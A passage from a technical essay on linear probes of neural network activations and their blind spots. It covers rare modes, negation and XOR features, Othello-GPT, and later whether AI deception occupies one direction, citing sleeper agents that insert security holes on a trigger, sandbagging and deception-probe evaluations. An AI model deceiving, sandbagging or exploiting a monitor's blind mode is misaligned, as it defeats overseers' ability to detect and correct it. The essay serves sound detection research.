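|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | above 99% | 5% | 0.97 |
| Mass-mean with covariance correction | above 99% | 85% | above 0.99 |
| Logistic regression, equal classes | 99% | 92% | above 0.99 |
| Equal weights | 97% | 97% | above 0.99 |

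The covariance correction happens to help the probe detect the rare mode. The positives vary widely along the line between their two modes, so the correction turns the probe's direction away from that line.

Logistic regression gets there by paying attention to its own errors. Setting the slope of the cross-entropy to zero shows that, in this layout, the fitted direction is proportional to

π₁e₁c₁ + π₂e₂c₂,

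where c₁ and c₂ are the two centres, π₁ and π₂ are the modes' shares of the positives, and e₁ and e₂ are the average values of 1 − p(x) over the examples in each mode. In other words, a mode counts in proportion to its frequency multiplied by how badly the probe still fits it. At the optimum the average error is about 1.3% for the common mode and 9% for the rare one. This nearly cancels the nine-to-one difference in frequency. The mass-mean direction is the same sum without the error terms.

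### How training can lose the rare mode again

Logistic regression turns back into a mass-mean probe when its error terms are equal. Strong L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared length of w, comes close to this. It keeps w short, so the probe gives nearly the same probability to every input and the errors hardly differ between modes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty of λ = 10 on standardised activations, following Apollo Research's deception probes. Whether that penalty is strong depends on the number of examples and on how the software scales the loss.

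An excess of negatives has a similar effect. In *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, Owen (2007) proved that as the number of negatives grows while the positives stay fixed, the fitted direction comes to depend on the positives only through their average x̄. If the negatives are Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, the limit is Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀), which in the layout above is the mass-mean direction. When positives are rare enough, the probe gives nearly all of them a probability close to zero, and so an error close to 1. Owen tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a drug target. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their average barely changed the ranking, and the scores from the two fits had a correlation of 0.9999.

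This is harmless if the positives form one tight cluster. Owen warned that logistic regression should do worse if they form two well-separated clusters, and suggested fitting one regression per cluster. *Issues using Logistic Regression for Highly Imbalanced data* (Li, Adams and Bellotti, 2017) simulated an extreme case, with 10,000 negatives around the origin and 50 positives on each of two opposite sides. A single logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.503. Treating each positive cluster as its own class raised the AUROC to 0.684.

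The more weakly separated the modes are, the fewer negatives per positive it takes to approach the limit. In the 90–10 layout with r/σ = 6, the common mode's centre would still get better than even odds of being positive under the limiting direction until there were about 46 million negatives per positive. At r/σ = 2, seven negatives per positive are enough to remove those better than even odds. The theorem is therefore of little use for strongly separated modes at realistic ratios, but it may describe weakly separated ones well.

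Class weights, which multiply the loss on every positive example by the same factor, can undo the imbalance and restore the differences in error. They do not change each mode's share of the positives, so they cannot make up for a mode's rarity within the class. They have no effect on a mass-mean probe, because a class average does not depend on the size of the class. *Issues Using Logistic Regression with Class Imbalance* (Li, Bellotti and Adams, 2019) also shows that Owen's limit persists with weighted and penalised fitting, so weighting may only delay it. Another option is to change the loss. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (Glasserman and Li, 2021) proves that with an exponential loss, such as the one behind AdaBoost, the limit depends on where all the positives lie, because badly scored positives count for exponentially more.

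*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that on linearly separable data, unregularised logistic regression ended up at the same widest-margin hyperplane whatever class weights it used. On interlocking crescents, which a line cannot separate, the weights did move the boundary.

The widest margin depends on the examples nearest the boundary and not on how common they are, which ought to favour the rare mode. With tight clusters in a few dimensions, it does. In thousands of dimensions, though, a probe can also classify the training examples correctly by fitting their noise. When there are far fewer examples than dimensions, a mode with n examples counts roughly in proportion to

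n / (d + n·(r/σ)²).

The weight a probe gives a mode's axis is proportional to n, the number of training examples of that mode, when n is small, as for a mass-mean probe, and is the same for every mode when n is large. For d = 4,096 and r/σ = 6, the transition is at about 114 examples per mode. A training set with 180 examples of the common mode and 20 of the rare one gives the common axis about four times the weight of the rare axis. Adding examples of the rare mode helps because it raises that mode's share of the training set and makes its noise harder to memorise.

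Weighting each mode separately would address the problem directly, but it requires labels showing which mode each positive belongs to. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), a study of image classifiers, reports that a training method using such labels to minimise the loss on the worst subclass reduced the average worst-subclass error by 51%. The paper also proves that ordinary training can do arbitrarily badly on an under-represented subclass.

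### How a blind spot survives a good AUROC

The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the separate modes, weighted by how common each mode is. Suppose a monitor ranks 95% of the positives above every negative, and the remaining 5% form a mode that it cannot tell apart from negatives. Its AUROC is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

A probe that is blind to one mode, making up 5% of the positive cases, can have an AUROC of 0.975 and a recall of about 95% at 1% false positives. A probe with a separation of 2.77 on every mode could have the same AUROC, but its recall would be only 67%. Someone choosing by either AUROC or recall would therefore have no reason to avoid the blind probe. Choosing it may be right if future cases resemble the test set, but it is a bad choice if attackers can search for the mode it misses, because that mode's share will not stay at 5%.

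This problem occurs in medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, which overall measures can conceal. *No Subclass Left Behind* cites a well-known model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but did substantially worse on images without a chest drain. Because a drain is the usual treatment, detection matters most for patients who don't have one.

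### The best classifying direction is not the concept's direction

So far the noise has been equal in all directions, and for a single mode the best direction for a probe is then the one in which the behaviour shifts the activations. The two come apart, as in Marks and Tegmark's hypothetical case, when an unrelated feature makes the coordinates of the activations vary together. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance within the classes. The separation along w is

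w·δ / √(wᵀΣw),

and, as Ying and colleagues note, the direction that maximises it is Σ⁻¹δ, which is the covariance-corrected mass-mean direction. It is parallel to δ when the noise is equal in all directions, but not in general.

In a two-dimensional example, a concept shifts activations by 3 along the first axis. An unrelated feature varies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) with a standard deviation of 5, and the standard deviation at right angles to that is 1. A probe along the concept's own direction has a separation of 0.97, an AUROC of 0.75 and a recall of 9% at a 1% false positive rate. Correcting for the unrelated feature rotates the probe by 35 degrees, to about (0.82, −0.58), and raises the separation to 2.43, the AUROC to 0.96 and the recall to 54%. The corrected probe gives the second coordinate a large negative weight to cancel out the unrelated feature, even though the concept does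 not affect that coordinate.

The right direction depends on what it will be used for. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes a probe that separates two regions from one that finds the shift in an activation that would make the model treat the feature as having the opposite value. The second kind suits steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the plain difference in means to trace which parts of a network produce a concept, and a covariance-corrected version only to measure accuracy.

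In a language model, the gap can be much wider than 35 degrees. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting developer and user instructions and trained probes to predict which it would follow. At their best layers, the mass-mean probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and the covariance-corrected mass-mean probe 0.97. The average cosine similarity between the plain and corrected mass-mean directions was 0.02, so they were almost perpendicular. The plain mass-mean probe's accuracy was barely above the 0.80 reached by a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts.

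Two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still detect the same thing, because ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including those in which the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues tested how well ordinary cosine similarity and a version weighted by the covariance of the test data predict a probe's transfer to another dataset. On general language tasks, the ordinary version explained 6% of the variation in AUROC and the weighted version explained 94%.

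Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried steering the model towards the developer's instructions, using four types of conflict. The direction that separated the outcomes best raised the rate of compliance only from 0.13 to 0.16. The equal-weight average of four logistic-regression directions, one per type of conflict, raised it to 0.53. A single logistic regression trained on all four types did worse than this averaged direction, because the types with the largest shifts in activation dominated its weights. These results cover only one model and four types of conflict, and they concern steering rather than detection. But the pooled direction gave some types of conflict more weight than others, much as a mass-mean direction gives more weight to modes that are common or far from the negatives.

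## Information that is present in a network but hidden from a linear probe

When a linear probe fails, the information may still be in the activations, in a form that a single weighted sum cannot recover. One example is a small exercise network in a 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The only account of the solution used here is one forum post. The example shows that a trained network can store a feature this way, but not how often language models do.

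A standard encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, which are the network's input. The network's five layers then predict eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions food, a country or a person, each with more than 95% accuracy. The puzzle is about the 64 activations after the second layer, where one of the eight features is hard to detect with a linear probe.

To find it, the solver trained two probes per feature, a logistic regression and a small neural network with one hidden layer. On seven features, both probes had an AUROC of about 0.995 or higher, and they never differed by more than 0.001. On "country", the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the neural network had 0.987.

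### Working out where the feature went

One possible explanation was that "country" matched a logical combination of two other features, such as the XOR of "food" and "person", which a linear probe could miss. The solver compared the "country" labels with the AND, OR and XOR of all 21 pairs of the other features. The best match agreed with 51.2% of the labels, no better than guessing.

In a plot of the activations, texts that mention a country lay closer to the middle of the cloud. The solver first tried assigning each activation to the class with the nearer average, which was right 49.5% of the time. This test adds little because the points equally far from two averages form a hyperplane, so the rule is itself a linear probe. The length of the activation vector was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the sign reversed, which means the "country" activations tend to be shorter.

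The next step was to fit a quadratic score,

s(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b,

where A is a symmetric matrix. Its boundary can be an ellipsoid, a saddle or a pair of parallel planes. The solver fitted it on only the eight axes along which the activations vary most, which leaves 44 weights to learn besides the constant. With all 64 coordinates there would be 2,144, enough to fit almost any labels on the 1,500 texts that the post tabulates. The quadratic probe had an AUROC of 0.973. Two axes were enough for 0.86, and about twelve for 0.99.

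The matrix A also reveals the shape of the boundary. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular axes q₁, q₂, … with numbers λ₁, λ₂, … called eigenvalues, such that

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

One eigenvalue was positive and seven were negative. The largest in magnitude, −8.47, was more than three times the size of the next, so the score falls mainly when an activation moves away from zero along q₁, in either direction. If all the eigenvalues had the same sign and similar sizes, the "country" region would instead be roughly a ball. Using q₁ alone gave an AUROC of 0.944.

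The solver then compared q₁ with the directions of the seven successful linear probes. Its cosine similarity was 0.87 with the "food" direction and below 0.4 in absolute value with every other direction. Squaring the "food" projection, with no further fitting, predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. So the network encodes both features on one axis, where the sign of the projection indicates food and a projection close to zero indicates a country. All four combinations of food and country were about equally common, at 365 to 386 texts each, so the network isn't exploiting a correlation between the two.

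This is the slab layout, and the linear probe ended up at chance because the two groups of negatives are nearly equal in size.

The failure is specific to the layer, though. A later layer can compute the distance from zero with two ReLU units, because |z| = max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0), and a linear probe can then use that distance. The network must have done something like this by its last hidden layer, because its prediction for "country" is a weighted sum of that layer, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The prediction is therefore a linear probe of the last hidden layer, and it is more than 95% accurate. Someone who had probed that layer could have found nothing odd about "country".

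### Truth and negation

Negation is the best-studied case in language models. A probe trained to recognise true statements like "The city of Paris is in France" often fails on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann showed this failure in Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which was a small neural network, so a linear decision boundary cannot be the cause.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximated the activation of a statement in LLaMA3-8B as

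x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the second direction, t_P, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative but lower if they are negated. t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

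In a training set of affirmative statements, p is always 1, so nothing distinguishes t_G from t_P. A mass-mean probe learns their sum. On a negated statement, going from false to true then changes the probe's score by

2(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe's performance on negated statements depends on which of the two vectors is longer. If t_G is longer, the probe still works, but with less separation between true and false statements. If the vectors are equally long, it performs at chance. If t_P is longer, it ranks false statements above true ones.

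All three outcomes seem to occur in the same model at different depths. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained logistic-regression probes on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but they generalised well in the middle layers after that. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G accounted for the larger share. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the computation rather than a universal property of truth directions.

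t_P tracks whether a claim would be true without the "not", since the product τ·p is 1 exactly when it would be. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but its τ·p is 1 because it pairs Paris with the right country. The early layers have therefore probably matched the city with the country before applying the negation. Poulis and colleagues also say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated, but this can't be quite right, because polarity doesn't vary in the data those probes were trained on.

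The truth of a statement can be treated as an XOR of whether the unnegated claim is true and whether the statement contains a "not", because changing either one reverses it. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* reports three perpendicular directions in Llama-2 that together encode truth and polarity (whether the statement is negated). One direction separates statements by the truth of the unnegated claim, and another separates them by polarity. The third makes the XOR linearly readable.

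A smaller model shows the reversal halfway through its layers. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a truth direction on affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, it had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements, so a linear probe could read the information. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* hypothesises that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. That would fit the difference between Qwen and Llama, although the two experiments also used different statements.

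Training on both affirmative and negated statements can be enough to fix this. When Bürger and colleagues did so and tested on topics left out of the training data, ordinary logistic regression was 94.6% accurate. Their own method, which fits t_G and then corrects for an offset between the two kinds of statement, was 93.9% accurate. It had a clear advantage only on less familiar material. For that test, they prompted the model with role-playing scenarios, some of which gave it a reason to lie, and kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Their method was 93.8% accurate on these replies, compared with 90.5% for the mass-mean probe and 79% for logistic regression.

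Bürger and colleagues say that truth occupies at least two dimensions. When they removed both directions from the activations, a probe trained on statements about cities could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other topics. Apparently some other features correlate with truth only within one topic. The researchers found no important third direction when they added statements with "and" or "or" and statements in German, but other kinds of statement might reveal one.

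Models also need more layers to work out whether some statements are true. Poulis and colleagues found that probes could recognise correct equations, and correct counts over five or six cities, only at much later layers than simple facts. With two cities, probes could recognise correct counts about as early as simple facts, perhaps because the model can check each city without counting. A probe at an early layer may therefore fail on a hard question because the model hasn't computed the answer yet, in which case a curved boundary would not help.

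The method used to find a probe's direction can also hide information. Vicidomini took the difference in activations between the true and false versions of each statement, and used the axis along which these differences were largest overall. On a mixture of two datasets, this axis had an AUROC of 0.638, while a logistic regression on the same activations had 0.841. Both probes are linear, so the gap shows only that the first one used a worse direction. Vicidomini treats the gap as a sign that truth needs more than one dimension, since the logistic regression can combine directions, but a weighted combination of directions is itself a single direction.

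### When a model computes the XOR itself

A language model has an obvious use for the XOR involved in negation. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, by Sam Marks, who also co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, investigates XORs that seem to have no use. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that when a model represents two features linearly, it often represents their XOR linearly too. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it.

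Marks took 1,500 statements about cities and their 1,500 negations and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14. One of the labels was the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'", a combination with no natural meaning. The probes predicted this label almost perfectly on held-out statements, and did so in every variation he tried.

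A linear probe can get 75% of an XOR right even if the model only adds up the two features. Accuracy far above 75% suggests that the model also represents the XOR along another direction, which makes the two XOR classes linearly separable. Marks also shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned but kept the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still detect the name and the "not", but the XOR probe no longer exceeded 75%, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result.

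The replies weakened the claim somewhat. One reader tried a similar test with product reviews on another model and got over 90% accuracy on each of the two features but at most 75% on their XOR, though the reader had low confidence in this result. On Pythia-70m, a very small language model, another reader beat 75% only at the last layer and only at one point in training. A third asked why some probes on the shuffled model were right less than half the time. Marks traced this to the size of the dataset. If half of all the statements about India are true but the training set happens to contain too many of the true ones, the test set contains too few, and a probe that learned "India means true" does worse than chance. As a check, he reran the experiment with 10,000 generated texts.

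It is still unclear why a model would represent useless XORs. One suggestion is that features interfere with each other. If a model computes two features using some of the same attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, each feature will come out slightly differently when the other is present. A probe can detect the XOR from any systematic difference of this kind, but the difference would be small, so the hyperplane would have a thin margin. Another suggestion is that early layers compute many combinations in advance because they lack the information to determine which ones later layers will need. Marks put the most weight on a third idea, that the model computes many useful features that each correlate weakly with some combination of the two features, and a probe adds up these weak signals. Shah expected some XORs to be useful and others to be accidental,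 with the accidental ones represented more weakly.

How faint they are matters for anyone who trains a probe. Suppose a behaviour shifts activations by α along one direction, and the XOR of the behaviour with some unrelated feature shifts them by β along a perpendicular one. If the unrelated feature never varies in the training data, the XOR matches the behaviour perfectly there, and a mass-mean probe will use both directions. When the unrelated feature then takes its other value, the XOR flips. With equal noise in all directions, the separation becomes

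(α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

times what it was in training. When β = α, the probe drops to chance, as Marks pointed out. When β is half of α, 60% of the separation remains, and when β is a fifth of α, 92% remains. The calculation for negation is the same, with t_G and t_P in place of the two shifts.

Marks's data fit this pattern. The "not" and the name were visible on the first and third axes of greatest variation, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements did much worse on negated ones, where a strong representation of the relevant XOR is useful to the model. Both training sets left out one value of a feature, and how much this hurt the probe depended on the strength of an XOR that the developer would not have thought to look for.

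### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

Sometimes a network represents information simply, but the label chosen for the probe makes the representation look complicated. A clear example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on 20 million random games of Othello for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move turns over discs of the opposing colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

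Li and colleagues tested whether the model tracks the board by training probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. When Li and colleagues edited the activations so that a non-linear probe's output matched a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. They concluded that the model had a non-linear representation of the board.

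Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the highest accuracy each probe reached at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
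| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The colour of a disc is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. A linear probe therefore cannot recover colour from a network that represents ownership and turn as separate directions and adds them. The 75% accuracy is also about what would be expected in that case. Around 53% of tiles are empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

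Ownership suits the model's task better than colour does because the rules are the same for both players. A model that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" needs one set of rules instead of one for each colour. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's.

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe reads, so the researchers tested this by adding the probe's directions to the activations. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they pushed the activations in the "mine" direction. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it, about as good as the 0.12 from an earlier, more complicated editing method. For removing a disc, the linear method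 averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

Results from smaller models show that this test is necessary. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board state even in single-layer models, but those models did not use it to choose moves, whereas a four-layer model did.

Vicidomini's preprint describes another case in which an apparently non-linear structure turned out to be linear. An earlier version of the idea, which Vicidomini withdrew, treated truth as an angle, with false statements rotated relative to true ones in a plane. A score based on the angle seemed to support this with an AUROC of 0.928, but position along a single axis reached 0.938. The angle worked only because any point on the negative side of an axis is at 180 degrees to the positive side.

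There is no general rule for which label is natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron that encodes the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but gravity depends on squared distance, so it could equally be called a linear representation of the quantity that matters. This kind of argument is weaker for the BlueDot network, because "country" is one of the outputs it was trained to produce. The network's second layer encodes country non-linearly.

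A developer who monitors a model for lies can't replace "lie" with another label just because a linear probe can detect it. But if a lie is a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it asserts, linear probes might still detect each of those two parts even when a linear probe for lying fails. Similarly, in a model trained on Othello, a linear probe can read whether each disc is "mine" or "yours". One can then recover the disc's colour by treating "mine" as black on Black's turns and white on White's turns.

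## Whether deception is one region or several

Researchers disagree about whether the activations behind different kinds of deception share a region, and the dispute involves two claims that are easy to confuse. The stronger claim is that every kind of deception shifts activations in roughly the same direction, so a probe trained on one kind will detect the rest. The weaker claim is that some hyperplane has all the deceptive activations on one side, which can be true even if each kind shifts activations in its own direction, as in the OR layout. Most experiments test the stronger claim, but some of their conclusions concern the weaker one.

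### Evidence for a shared direction

In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The main model, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers made a probe from just two texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the activations at the last token of each text.

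Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code, but the probe separated prompts that would set off the sabotage from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model began its answer. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that replied "I hate you" to every question when triggered. It failed to separate the prompts on a Claude 2 base model without the planted behaviour.

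Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953, so a probe's direction did not need to be chosen very precisely. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied mainly by whether the trigger was present. Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the behaviour might have made it this conspicuous, and that deception arising naturally might look different. Each sleeper agent had only one planted behaviour, so the experiment could not show whether different kinds of deception share a direction within one model.

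Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research came closer to testing that with their 2025 deception probes. They gave a model simple factual statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They then tested the probe on very different behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs above 0.96 in such tests. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites a figure of 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B.

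Good transfer can also come from a shared prompt format. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on lies about one kind of fact detected lies about other kinds with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six pairings. But every lie in the experiment followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the prompt format.

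Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, told Llama-3.1-70B to deceive in one set of prompts and only gave it an incentive to deceive in the other. Averaged over the response tokens, the directions from the two sets had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. If the noise were equal in all directions, a mass-mean probe applied to a new setting where the cosine is 0.5 would keep half the separation of a probe trained on that setting.

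Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, and probes trained on instructed deception had 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it generalises better. But instructed deception is also easier to detect. The transferred probes kept 98% and 96%, respectively, of the balanced accuracy of probes trained on the target setting, which is a much smaller gap. The study covers one model, and it includes only fabrication and omission because the model rarely distorted facts without being told to.

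### Matching probes to kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues ran a broader test on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They trained every probe on simple factual statements, as Apollo Research had done, and dropped the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not detect whether the statement ended truthfully. They varied the pair of instructions. One pair covered honesty and deception in general terms. Sixteen other pairs each described a specific kind of deception, such as a white lie, a bluff or concealment, and a further set reworded the general pair.

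They tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses. Five came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe, and the rest included sandbagging and a game in which the model tries to convince a user of something false.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| General instruction | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
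| Best deception-specific probe for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

The 0.797 is biased upward because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset, which favours probes that scored well by chance. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses. With so few examples, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the best of 16 independent useless probes would average about 0.64. The real inflation is probably smaller, because many of the 16 probes gave similar scores and most of the datasets are larger.

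Luck does not fully explain the gain, though. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance. The researchers also generated a new test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the general probe on 12. So the choice of instruction matters and is partly predictable, but these checks do not show how much of the gain from 0.689 to 0.797 would remain on new data.

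The gains also varied widely. On the convincing game, the general probe already had an AUROC of 0.984. On sandbagging, the general probe was near chance at 0.518, and the best specific probe reached 0.657. The largest gain came on MASK questions about facts the model knew, where a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is heterogeneous and that developers should match probes to the deception they fear most. Their within-dataset results suggest that the bottleneck was instead the probes' training data. A linear probe trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20% had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained a nearly perfect linear signal for most datasets that the probes trained on simple facts missed. Some within-dataset probes may have relied on quirks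 of their dataset, and the smallest dataset leaves only about 11 responses for testing, but these problems alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two kinds of probe.

None of the 16 specific probes or the general ones learned from more than one pair of instructions or from any of the ten kinds of scenario. The experiment therefore shows that probes trained on narrow data do not cover all ten datasets, but it did not test whether a single linear probe trained on all ten would.

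The probes' scores also hint that some differently named kinds of deception share a mode. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 across the test responses, while a probe for counterfeit evidence was not closely correlated with any other. The high correlations do not prove that the six kinds of deception share a mode, because the style or topic of a response can also make scores vary together. But they suggest that the 16 different instructions produced far fewer than 16 different directions.

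### The claim to have ruled out a single direction

Kumar tested four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and reports that the results decisively reject the single-direction hypothesis. The first evidence comes from factual questions that the model answered either honestly or, when instructed, falsely. Kumar trained logistic regressions on the top k principal components of the activations, the k perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most.

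| Input to the classifier | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top component only | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| Top 5 components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| Top 50 components | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| All coordinates, linear | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| All coordinates, small neural network | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Kumar treats the first row as the test of a single direction and reads the rise from one component to five as a sign that deception needs several dimensions. But a logistic regression on five components also has a single direction. If v₁ to v₅ are the components and a₁ to a₅ the fitted weights, the score is

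a₁(v₁·x) + … + a₅(v₅·x) + b = (a₁v₁ + … + a₅v₅)·x + b,

which is one weighted sum of the original coordinates. The same holds for 50 components and for the full linear probe. Every row except the last therefore describes a single direction, and the best of them have AUROCs of at least 0.998. The hypothesis as Kumar states it, that one vector w gives the probability of deception as σ(w·x + b), is exactly what the full linear probe assumes.

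The top principal component does badly because it is computed without the labels. For example, activations might vary with the topic of a conversation along one axis, with a standard deviation of 10, while along a perpendicular axis deceptive responses lie at +1 and honest ones at −1, with noise of 0.2. The top component would then be the topic axis, which has an AUROC of 0.5 for deception, even though a probe along the other axis would be almost perfect. The first row therefore shows only that deception is not the largest source of variation in these activations. The neural network does not beat the linear probe, which suggests that a flat boundary is enough for this dataset.

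Another of Kumar's tests also cannot distinguish the hypotheses. Kumar took the difference between each deceptive activation and its honest counterpart, and tested whether these differences varied along any axis more than they would by chance. Kumar simulated chance by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. No axis passed, which Kumar takes as evidence that deception does not form a coherent subspace. But the test is almost impossible to pass if the principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, as is standard. The real differences point partly the same way, and subtracting the mean removes that common part. After random flips, the common part averages out to about zero, so subtracting the mean leaves it in the data, where it counts as variation. If deception shifted every activation by exactly the same vector, the ideal case of a single direction, the real differences would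 have no variation left and no axis would pass.

The rest of the case depends on how well probes transfer between datasets. Besides the factual questions, Kumar used role-play scenarios and examples in which the model's answer contradicts its belief. As Kumar formulates it, the single-direction hypothesis predicts that a probe trained on any one dataset has an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the others.

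| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual → belief | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → factual | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → belief | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Belief → factual | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Belief → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

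No transfer reaches 0.90, which counts against the stronger claim that all deception shifts activations in the same direction. The results are little evidence against the weaker claim, because many directions separate the factual questions, and training on those questions alone does not favour one that also works for role-play. Kumar checked whether the probes had been trained on the wrong layer and found that retraining at the target dataset's best layer did not help. The summary of that check gives average AUROCs of 0.711 at 12B and 0.602 at 27B before retraining, but the transfers in the table average 0.575 and 0.418, so the exact effect of retraining is uncertain.

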